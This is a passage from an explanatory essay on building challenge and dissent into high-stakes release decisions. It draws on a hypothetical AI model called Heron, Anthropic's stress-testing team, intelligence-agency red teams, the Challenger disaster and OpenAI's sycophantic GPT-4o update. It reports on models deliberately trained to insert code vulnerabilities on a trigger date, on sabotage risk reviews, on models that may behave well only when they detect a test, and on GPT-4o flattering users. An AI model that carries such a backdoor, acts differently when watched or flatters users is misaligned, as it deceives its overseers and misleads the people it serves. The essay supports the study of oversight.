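A sincere objection also gives the chief executive information that an assigned one cannot. A devil's advocate objects whatever the evidence, so only their arguments are informative. If a biologist who approved every earlier model refuses to approve Heron, the refusal itself is a reason to look again.

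### A critic who stays

The experiments ended within hours. Heron's embedded challenger stays for four months, and perhaps for several models in a row, and so has far better access to the evidence.

Samuel Bowman co-wrote Anthropic's first report on whether its models might commit sabotage. According to his *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), most of the last several months of work went into gathering information, such as who would notice if a model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people. The work turned up a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the ways a model could do serious harm. An outsider with two weeks and a finished report would have little chance of finding it.

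An embedded challenger can lose independence through ordinary work. In June, Heron's challenger proposes three better tests and the team adopts two of them. By August the challenger is defending those tests against criticism. The challenger has become friends with the testers, the same manager writes everyone's performance reviews, and a delay would disrupt everyone's autumn. Nobody has pressured the challenger, who may not notice the change.

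Colleagues can also get used to a critic. George Ball, an under secretary of state, sincerely argued against escalating the Vietnam War inside President Lyndon Johnson's administration. Ball's memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern*, recalls that Johnson took to calling him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard about the disagreement would think he was only playing a part. James Thomson, a former official, wrote in the 1968 article *How Could Vietnam Happen?* that the others invited Ball to speak from time to time. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and let the others feel that they had given the opposing case a full hearing, while the escalation continued.

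Nemeth's experiments suggest the label "devil's advocate" may have reduced Ball's influence somewhat, because people responded less to a devil's advocate even when they knew the advocate believed the assigned position. But Johnson knew Ball's arguments well and may simply have found other advisers more convincing.

In the worked model above, embedded challenge did best partly because the company had a 60 per cent chance of acting on what the challenger found. If familiarity lowered that to 42 per cent, the challenger would be worth slightly less than a pre-mortem in January. To prevent this, a company could rotate the post, though it would lose some knowledge each time. Or it could have the challenger report to someone outside the release team. Israel's military intelligence went further and gave the job to a permanent unit.

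### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic has a team of embedded challengers. Evan Hubinger started the Alignment Stress-Testing team in early 2024 to look for ways the company's methods for making models behave as intended could fail. In a talk that October, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) called the team a "second line of defence" behind the staff who test models and build safeguards. The team carried out the internal review that Anthropic's policy already required before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision.

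The team's work goes beyond those reports. Hubinger, who posts on the forum LessWrong as evhub, writes in *evhub's shortform* that one of the team's core responsibilities is to find any place where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake. He asks the public for criticism but warns that replies are unlikely because they might reveal something private.

The team also experiments on models that it deliberately trains to have dangerous habits. It calls them model organisms, after the animals that biologists use to study disease. One set of models inserted vulnerabilities into code when it appeared to be the following year, and the safety training that the researchers tried did not remove the habit. Models like these can be used to test a safety argument. For example, Heron's challenger could train a copy of Heron to sabotage code and put the copy through the summer's tests. If the copy passed,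 the original's pass would be very weak evidence that it is safe.

In 2025 the team reviewed a trial report on whether Claude Opus 4, then a recent Anthropic model, might sabotage the work of its users or its developer. The report judged the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review. Bowman says that the team had the same information as the people who wrote the report, checked the facts, analysed many of the results independently and in effect wrote a critique. The team disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

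Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) add in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the team's review and an outside review by the non-profit METR both raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish the report and both reviews without waiting for consensus.

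Bowman and colleagues say that the drafting and the two reviews substantially changed their account of how sabotage might happen. They say the process also supported changes to training that were meant to make a model's written reasoning a more faithful guide to what it is doing. But they sent their main draft for review on 20 August, and Opus 4 had come out in May, so the review could not affect that launch. According to Anthropic (2025), later edits to the report were meant to describe the existing situation more clearly, not to introduce new safeguards. The team also wrote a separate report on the evidence that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's capability thresholds, a question that bears more directly on a release. Anthropic gave that report to METR but did not include it in the published document.

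The reviewers, Ziegler and Hubinger, were only partly independent. They worked for Anthropic and took part in several rounds of revision, so by October they were judging a text they had helped to shape. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses that METR saw a draft of their review, so the two verdicts were not entirely separate. But Ziegler and Hubinger were free to agree with the report, which makes their agreement more informative than anything a devil's advocate could have offered. Because they did agree, the pilot can't show what Anthropic would do if the team found a model too dangerous to use.

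The team kept this role in 2026. It reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a draft with METR (2026). In April, Anthropic let the team read the passages it had cut from the public version of a risk update on its model Mythos Preview, and committed to asking the team whether the cuts were appropriate. Outsiders need someone to do this because they can't tell whether a redacted passage hides a security detail or something embarrassing to the company.

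Internal critics can still miss something that the whole company has overlooked, because they may share their colleagues' picture of its systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. But whatever comments staff made on the draft of its February 2026 risk report, the published version did not consider these platforms as a source of risk.

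### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model could argue against a release without a career to protect or friends to disappoint. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested such a critic on groups making decisions with advice from another AI. They built four versions, which objected either to the AI's advice or to the majority's opinion, with or without conversation. They found some evidence that objecting to the advice helped groups rely on it more appropriately. The critic usually added little to people's workload, and they preferred the versions that could converse. Heron's team might likewise have an AI critic challenge an automated grader's verdict that Heron had passed a test.

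*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) studied differences in rank by putting 48 people into groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. When a language model supplied counterarguments, people were more satisfied with the discussion and the outcome, particularly the juniors. That might encourage a junior tester to speak up, but satisfaction is a poor sign of a good decision. In the 1986 experiment, the consensus groups were the most satisfied and made the weakest recommendations.

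If Nemeth's results apply to machines, a model that everyone knows was told to object should be a weak substitute for a real dissenter. It could still be good at finding facts the group has not discussed. Anthropic tried something close to this in August 2026. According to The Next Web, the company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

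The resulting review began with a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing a report on Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One part was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also cut an incident that was among the most informative about its models' behaviour. The review added that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the stated level of risk, which readers could not tell from the conclusion alone.

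A model that Anthropic trained may share the company's blind spots, and a model with dangerous goals would be a bad judge of a report on that danger. But staff could check these criticisms against the company's records. Anthropic called them fair, published them, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. The review took 24 minutes, so the company could have run one on every earlier draft.

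## What have intelligence agencies learned from building challenge into analysis?

Intelligence agencies have tried for fifty years to make challenge a routine part of their work, on questions where a mistake could lead to war. They have only occasionally measured the results, and most of the best-known cases are famous because something went wrong. Their history is therefore more useful for learning how challenge fails than for estimating how often it works.

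### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence misread the intentions of Egypt and Syria before they attacked Israel in October 1973. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, the service created a control department the next year to check and contradict the assessments of other branches. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for, roughly, "on the contrary".

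Before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit reportedly challenged the prevailing view that Hamas wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the officer did so four times in three weeks. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia. The officer sent papers making this argument to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and repeated it at two meetings, one of them attended by the head of military intelligence.

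This account draws on a letter the officer wrote in December, already knowing what had happened. As reported, the warning concerned Hamas's motives and did not describe a mass invasion, so a commander who believed it would still have had to guess what to prepare for.

The unit was weak by then. According to All Israel News, it had two officers, who could challenge only the Research Division's assessments, not those of the whole intelligence branch. Because the unit had to oppose the accepted view every time, its objections were also easier to discount.

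A sincere objector, "V", a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit 8200, did no better. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes an email to senior intelligence officers from late September or early October, in which V wrote that Hamas's attack plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." V was junior and contradicted something senior officers took for granted. The unit's head had an argument about why Hamas might attack and V had evidence of how, so each would have been more persuasive with the other's material.

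The Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas nearly launched a mass invasion three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, and that Israeli intelligence learned of this only after the war began. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the main failure was that nobody at any level had considered such an invasion. Anyone warning of one in late September 2023 had to introduce the idea and prove it within days. Two years earlier, someone could have asked how the border would hold if Hamas tried to invade, without needing evidence that an attack was coming.

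Israel has since enlarged the unit, extended its authority to all of military intelligence and promoted its head to brigadier general. A larger and more senior unit will be harder to ignore, but commanders can still listen to its objections without acting on them.

### An American plan that nobody adopted

American agencies also missed the 1973 war. Two days before it began, they jointly judged that major hostilities were unlikely. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) recounts that William Colby, the director of central intelligence, afterward wrote to Henry Kissinger that analysis needed some automatic challenge to the consensus. Colby's staff spent most of 1974 working out what form the challenge should take.

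In interviews, many of the managers who would have to work with a devil's advocate disliked the idea. One thought that people playing the role drift towards extreme positions because everyone knows they are acting. Another asked what a policymaker should do with a second opinion that the agencies themselves did not believe. The managers also disagreed about timing. Some wanted a devil's advocate before anyone wrote a paper, and others wanted one after a draft existed. Many preferred to have no separate challenger and to let working-level analysts deal with disagreements as early as possible.

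That preference is weak evidence for early challenge because the managers had an interest in the answer. The same study noted that the options they found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real effect. When colleagues settle a disagreement in the first week, they leave no record of it, and nobody senior has to respond.

Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought the managers had the wrong audience in mind. He wanted the challenger to help the analysts notice what they had overlooked, and saw no need to send customers a rival view. He thought the best challenger would be someone who did not share the experts' preconceptions and did not read all the daily intelligence.

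In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate throughout the life of a paper, but only for papers that were unusually important, contained clearly controversial judgements, or would do serious damage if wrong. In the most dangerous cases the advocate and the paper's lead officer would report to the director in writing. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

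### Team B

The next attempt came from outside the agencies. In August 1975, a board of advisers to the president asked for a competing analysis because it believed that the annual estimates of Soviet nuclear strength were too low. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three groups of outsiders, each called a B Team, examined air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives while government analysts were updating their estimate. The challenge therefore came midway through the process, from people who had access to the evidence and no responsibility for the draft.

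According to Marchio, the teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The third team, under the historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic against the government's analysts. Someone leaked it, and opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, used it to support their case. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who designed many of the methods that analysts now use, remembered the exercise as entrenched warfare between old adversaries.

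People still disagree about whether Pipes's team was right. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that the team identified real faults, such as judging each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and that some of these faults persist. *Remembering Team B*, published by Militarist Monitor, a site hostile to the team, cites Anne Hessing Cahn's history, which found that some CIA figures the team criticised as too low were in fact too high, especially those for military spending. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* examined both sides' methods but declined to judge whose estimates were correct.

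A release committee can learn more from the difference between the three teams than from the dispute over the Soviet Union. All three were brought in from outside at the same stage, but two had technical questions that evidence could largely settle, while the third had to work out what Soviet leaders wanted. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose the outsiders after the board had already concluded that the estimates were too low. A panel can be independent of the people it reviews and still be chosen by someone who wants a particular answer. Heron's developer could make the same mistake in the opposite direction by choosing outside reviewers who have never objected to a launch.

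### Dissent in the Iraq estimate

In autumn 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war with Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrote a national estimate of Iraq's weapons in about three weeks. Most judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and cited its purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for enriching uranium.

The dissenters were specialists inside the system who objected while the agencies were drafting the estimate. Experts at the Department of Energy, which knows more about enrichment than any other part of the government, thought the tubes were probably not for enrichment. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and also found no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear programme. The estimate's opening summary included this view at some length. A public version released a few days later mentioned a disagreement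 about the tubes but left out the names of the dissenting agencies and the State Department's broader objection. Congress authorised the war the following week. After the invasion, inspectors concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets.

The procedure worked by the usual standards, since the dissenters were expert and sincere, they were right about the tubes, and their views went to the people who would decide. But nobody had to answer them before acting. It is hard to know whether an answer would have changed anything, because the president's advisers had already moved far toward war. The Department of Energy had also weakened its dissent by accepting, on other evidence, that the nuclear programme was under way.

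The agencies all agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong, and there was no real dissent to correct the error. In 1974 General Daniel Graham, whose staff worked on Colby's plan, had suggested adding an artificial dissent to estimates that passed unanimously year after year. The judgment about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons would have been a good candidate.

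### The review before the bin Laden raid

By early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had a photograph of him there. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, had worked for the commission that investigated the Iraq intelligence failure. In late April, days before President Barack Obama had to decide on a raid, Leiter had a small group that included analysts new to the case look for other explanations for the evidence.

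According to participants' later accounts, the group found no explanation that fitted the evidence better, but it was less confident than the CIA's own team. The lead CIA analyst put the chance that bin Laden was there at about 95 per cent, while the new group's lowest estimate was 40. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60 and told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than this one. Obama concluded that the odds were about even and ordered the raid, which killed bin Laden on 2 May.

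The late review did not change the decision. It probably gave Obama a better idea of how uncertain the evidence was, and it would have been valuable if the new analysts had found a better explanation. The raid's success is not evidence that the group's doubts were misplaced, because events with a 40 per cent chance happen quite often.

### Reforms after 2001

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a "red cell" to think unconventionally. The CIA Red Cell wrote papers meant to provoke thought, not to present the agency's settled view. Readers understood this, which solved one of the problems managers had raised in 1974 but also made the papers easier to set aside.

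After the Iraq failure, Congress put the idea into law in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Act created a director of national intelligence, whose duties included seeing that agencies carried out "alternative analysis", which the Act also calls red team analysis. In 2007 the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set standards for written analysis. Under the directive, analysts should, among other things, describe how reliable their sources are, separate assumptions from judgements, and consider alternatives. Challenge thus became part of an ordinary analyst's job at the drafting stage, as many of the managers in 1974 had wanted.

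To meet these demands, agencies trained analysts in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for organising an argument and exposing its weak points. These include devil's advocacy, a milder version of Team A and Team B, and the key assumptions check, in which analysts list what their conclusion depends on and ask what would follow if each item were false.

### Do the techniques make analysts more accurate?

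Agencies adopted these methods with little testing. In a pilot study for the research organisation RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that none of the agencies they asked routinely measured whether the techniques helped. They also read 63 papers from 2013 and 2014, about ten years after the Act had encouraged the methods, and found signs of a technique in 18: 6 of 29 from the CIA, 4 of 14 from the National Intelligence Council, and 8 of 20 in a mixed sample. In two of the council's four, the technique appeared only in a box or an appendix.

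The 18 papers generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. Considering more outcomes helps readers who have to prepare for surprises. But the three researchers judged quality by reading the papers. They knew which ones used a technique, and they did not check whether the predictions came true. One paper set out two rival forecasts in the Team A and Team B style without indicating whether any analysts disagreed, which a policymaker would have wanted to know.

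Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock gave reasons in 2018 to expect disappointing results. According to the University of Texas at Austin's summary of their paper, they questioned whether the techniques improve analysis when nobody can reliably detect overcorrection. A method that makes people less confident helps only those who were too confident, and Mandel had already found that one group of intelligence analysts were underconfident in their forecasts. They also warned that breaking a judgement into many small steps can make it less consistent, because each step is another chance to apply a vague rule differently.

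The most thorough tests concern analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique Heuer developed to stop analysts from looking only for support for their favourite theory. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then scores every pairing from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative scores and favours the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, show that this can produce odd results. A hypothesis that four facts strongly support and one strongly contradicts scores −2, so it ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction, which scores −1.

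Researchers tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answer, a 46 per cent chance that he was from the Conda tribe. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work from the same experiment.

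| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Final answer agreed with their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of each trait | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The method made no clear difference to accuracy. The gaps in the first and fourth rows could easily be due to chance, and the researchers could check the third row for only 16 of the untrained analysts. Trained analysts were much better at recognising which traits were informative, but this did not lead to better answers. Only 5 of the 25 followed the rule to count only negative scores. A defender of the method could say that the test missed its strengths, because real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues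 reply that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one.

Simple arithmetic helped far more. Many analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's figures to total 100 per cent, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 people then cut it to 9, and averaging just three people's figures gave most of this further improvement. Some of the improvement from averaging was mechanical, since averaging random guesses also reduced their error, but only the real analysts' averaged figures ranked the tribes more accurately as the groups grew.

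Other tests have had mixed results. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either the method or general information about bias, and the two groups ended up with similar views of a suspect's guilt. But *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) reports that a different technique, for defining the questions an analyst should ask, helped people spot important information and improved their accuracy. There are dozens of structured analytic techniques, so a poor result for one is weak evidence about the rest.

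In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson defends the techniques because they leave a record of the reasoning that colleagues can review and correct as events unfold, which is worth having even if accuracy improves only slightly. That defence depends on someone comparing the record with what happened. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want analysts to combine structured techniques with forecasting methods, which would make that comparison easier.

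### What carries over to a model release

Unlike an intelligence agency, a release committee can usually produce more evidence. Israeli officers could not rerun Hamas's preparations to observe them more closely, but if one of Heron's testers suspects that the model behaved well because it recognised a test, the team can disguise the test and run it again. The team can therefore check by experiment an objection that would have remained a difference of opinion in the Iraq estimate, provided the objector speaks while there is time to run one. This is a stronger reason for challenge during testing than the intelligence cases provide.

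The committee is at a disadvantage because its own company produced the evidence and will profit from a favourable answer. Intelligence analysts come under political pressure, but when the CIA counted Soviet missiles, it was assessing something another country had built. Heron's developer chose the tests, ran them and wrote the summary. An outsider who checks only the reasoning in the risk report could find no flaws in it and still not notice that the developer had left out a test.

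The grid could help Heron's team choose tests, which is where it did best in the experiment. The team might be comparing the hypothesis that the model is safe with the hypothesis that it behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being watched. A clean result on an obvious test fits both, so it cannot help the team decide between them, however often the test is repeated. A clean result on a well-disguised test fits the first much better. The team can draw this grid in spring, before it spends the summer collecting results from obvious tests. It should then ask at least three people for separate probabilities and average them, instead of adding up scores.

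Analysts estimate what is true, but a committee has to decide what to do, so a disagreement about the facts matters only if it could change the decision. Obama was willing to act at even odds, so the gap between 60 and 95 per cent made little difference. Heron's committee would never release a model that was as likely as not to cause a disaster, so its critical range is much lower. In the worked model above, a delay in September loses 20 units and prevents 100 units of harm if the flaw is real, so it is worthwhile once the chance of a flaw passes 20 per cent. Two reviewers who estimate that chance at 2 and 15 per cent should therefore both vote to launch, while two who estimate it at 15 and 25 per cent should vote differently even though their estimates are closer, and more testing would be worthwhile. If the flaw would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, and the first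 two reviewers should also vote differently.

Wilson's conditions from 1975 would suit an AI company that cannot assign a full-time challenger to every model. The company could appoint one from the start of testing when a mistake would be very harmful or hard to undo, as with an open-weights release, and rely on ordinary criticism for a minor update to a hosted model. The Iraq estimate suggests also appointing one when the specialists all agree.

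## What happens when the objection comes at the final review?

Heron's outside reviewer objected nine days before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had only one evening to object to the launch of Challenger. On 27 January 1986, they asked NASA not to launch in the cold forecast for the next morning. NASA launched anyway. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster joint and let hot gas escape, and 73 seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

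The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony from people on both sides of the argument. Its record shows almost hour by hour how a late objection can fail.

### The night before Challenger

NASA already had a final review. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and increasingly senior managers then checked them, finishing about two weeks before launch. Challenger passed on 15 January, and nobody had mentioned the O-ring problems in several inches of paperwork. The engineers therefore had to reopen a question that NASA had officially closed.

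They got the chance because a NASA manager asked Thiokol whether the forecast cold was a concern, after high crosswinds had forced NASA to call off the launch on 27 January. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon. By 8.45 that evening they had faxed their charts, some handwritten, for a telephone conference with NASA staff at the launch site in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters.

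Each joint had a primary O-ring and a backup. When the joint flexed at ignition, the primary ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber is harder and would seal more slowly, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Hot gas could then get past the primary ring. The backup would probably seal during the first 170 milliseconds but was less reliable after that.

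The best evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F, the coldest so far. Engineers afterwards found jet-black grease between the two rings, a sign that hot gas had got through. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left more soot and that it was darker. When NASA staff asked him to put a number on the danger, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get more data on how cold affected the rubber.

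The engineers could have made a stronger case from past flights. The commission later pointed out that the discussion had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. When flights without damage are included, O-rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers for not using more convincing graphics, a charge that the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* examines. The criticism is harsh, given that the engineers had one afternoon to prepare, but it suggests that a late objector should look for evidence in existing records before asking for new tests.

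Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. He objected that the company was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. But he also said he would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch just by repeating its recommendation.

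Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for them again and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision without the engineers. Back on the call, Thiokol recommended launching. It now argued that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive, that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the backup would seal if the primary failed. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

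Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he felt that he had to prove the motor would not work, which nobody could have done. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Because the burden of proof had been reversed, the missing data on cold rubber became a reason to launch, when it would usually have been a reason to wait.

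The officials with final authority never heard the argument. At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to report that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but he did not mention the O-rings. NASA had a written launch criterion for weather in the recovery area but none for the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled at his own level. The next morning, an inspection crew measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster and didn't report it, because no criterion covered that either. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about Thiokol's temperature limit. He said this with hindsight, but the commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the people deciding had known all the facts.

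A second objection that morning failed for a different reason. Rockwell, which built the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, was worried that ice from the launch tower might damage it, though the ice turned out not to cause the accident. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew it was not safe to launch. At the meeting, one of them said that Rockwell could not assure NASA that launching was safe. Aldrich took this as a caution about a small extra risk, and nobody from Rockwell called back to insist. The commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for appearing to demand proof of danger.

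### How NASA came to accept the risk

In the thirteenth month of her research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave up the familiar explanation she had started with, that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overruled their engineers. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the records changed her mind.

The commission had criticised Mulloy for repeatedly waiving a formal launch constraint imposed after O-ring damage in 1985. Vaughan found that the constraint required an extra review before each flight, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review, so NASA staff were following the rules. From 1977 onwards, engineers had also repeatedly found damage, treated it as a warning, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, it became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Vaughan called this process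 the normalization of deviance.

Engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written some of those reassuring analyses themselves. Senior managers saw little of the uncertainty behind them, because arguments that lasted a day at the lowest level of review had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

Vaughan also found that the commission heard from an unrepresentative group. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching, which could still be true if the engineers who supported it kept quiet. The same booster engineers had previously won a two-month launch delay, so NASA did not always ignore them.

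Boisjoly had a point when he complained to Vaughan about her manuscript, "You make us sound like puppets." Years of accepting damage explain why the managers thought the risk was familiar, but Mason still chose to leave the engineers out of the final decision, and Mulloy chose not to tell Aldrich about their objection. Vaughan's account also overlaps with the commission's more than is usually suggested, since the commission itself traced how NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the joint's fault, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it.

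Vaughan's history suggests that 1985 would have been a better time to object. After the cold flight that January, engineers realised they needed data on temperature and erosion. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the work remained a low priority, partly because NASA thought Florida was unlikely to get that cold again. If someone had pressed for tests that spring, Boisjoly might have had a number to give NASA when it asked for one.

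### An authority outside the programme

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to treating it as a maintenance problem. The investigators compared this with the O-rings. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter containing that comparison. The chapter therefore does not independently confirm her theory.

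The evidence about NASA's safety staff does not depend on that theory. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that its head lacked direct authority and that safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes and centres whose work they checked. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board concluded that this was not true in practice.

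The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Spaceflight Now reproduces the details. Only the authority could waive a technical requirement. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in a report by Warwick.

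A simpler proposal, made by a task force in 2002, would have given safety staff one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent group should be able to halt launch preparations. Someone who receives a key only at the end may, like Thiokol's engineers, have one night to reopen a question that everyone else considers closed. A body that rules on every waiver would have had to consider the O-rings in 1985 and again before each later flight, so it would have come to the last evening's discussion already knowing the subject.

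NASA set up a version of this authority in its chief engineer's office. A task group quoted by SpaceRef reviewed the changes and found that the shuttle managers no longer directly controlled technical requirements. At Heron's developer, the equivalent would be someone outside the release team who alone could excuse the team from repeating its safety tests.

### The GPT-4o update that "felt" slightly off

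In April 2025, testers at OpenAI had a vague objection to a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

The trouble began in training, when OpenAI combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the model could get more reward by being agreeable. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

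OpenAI then ran automated tests of the combined model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests could block a release, but they focused on harm that a malicious user might do. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing the results.

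The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not asked the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release checks also did not include a test for sycophancy.

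OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a feeling that the testers could not fully explain, and it chose the numbers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, considered this the biggest mistake. He pointed out that the company had let automated tests and user trials overrule the checks it used to catch what those tests missed.

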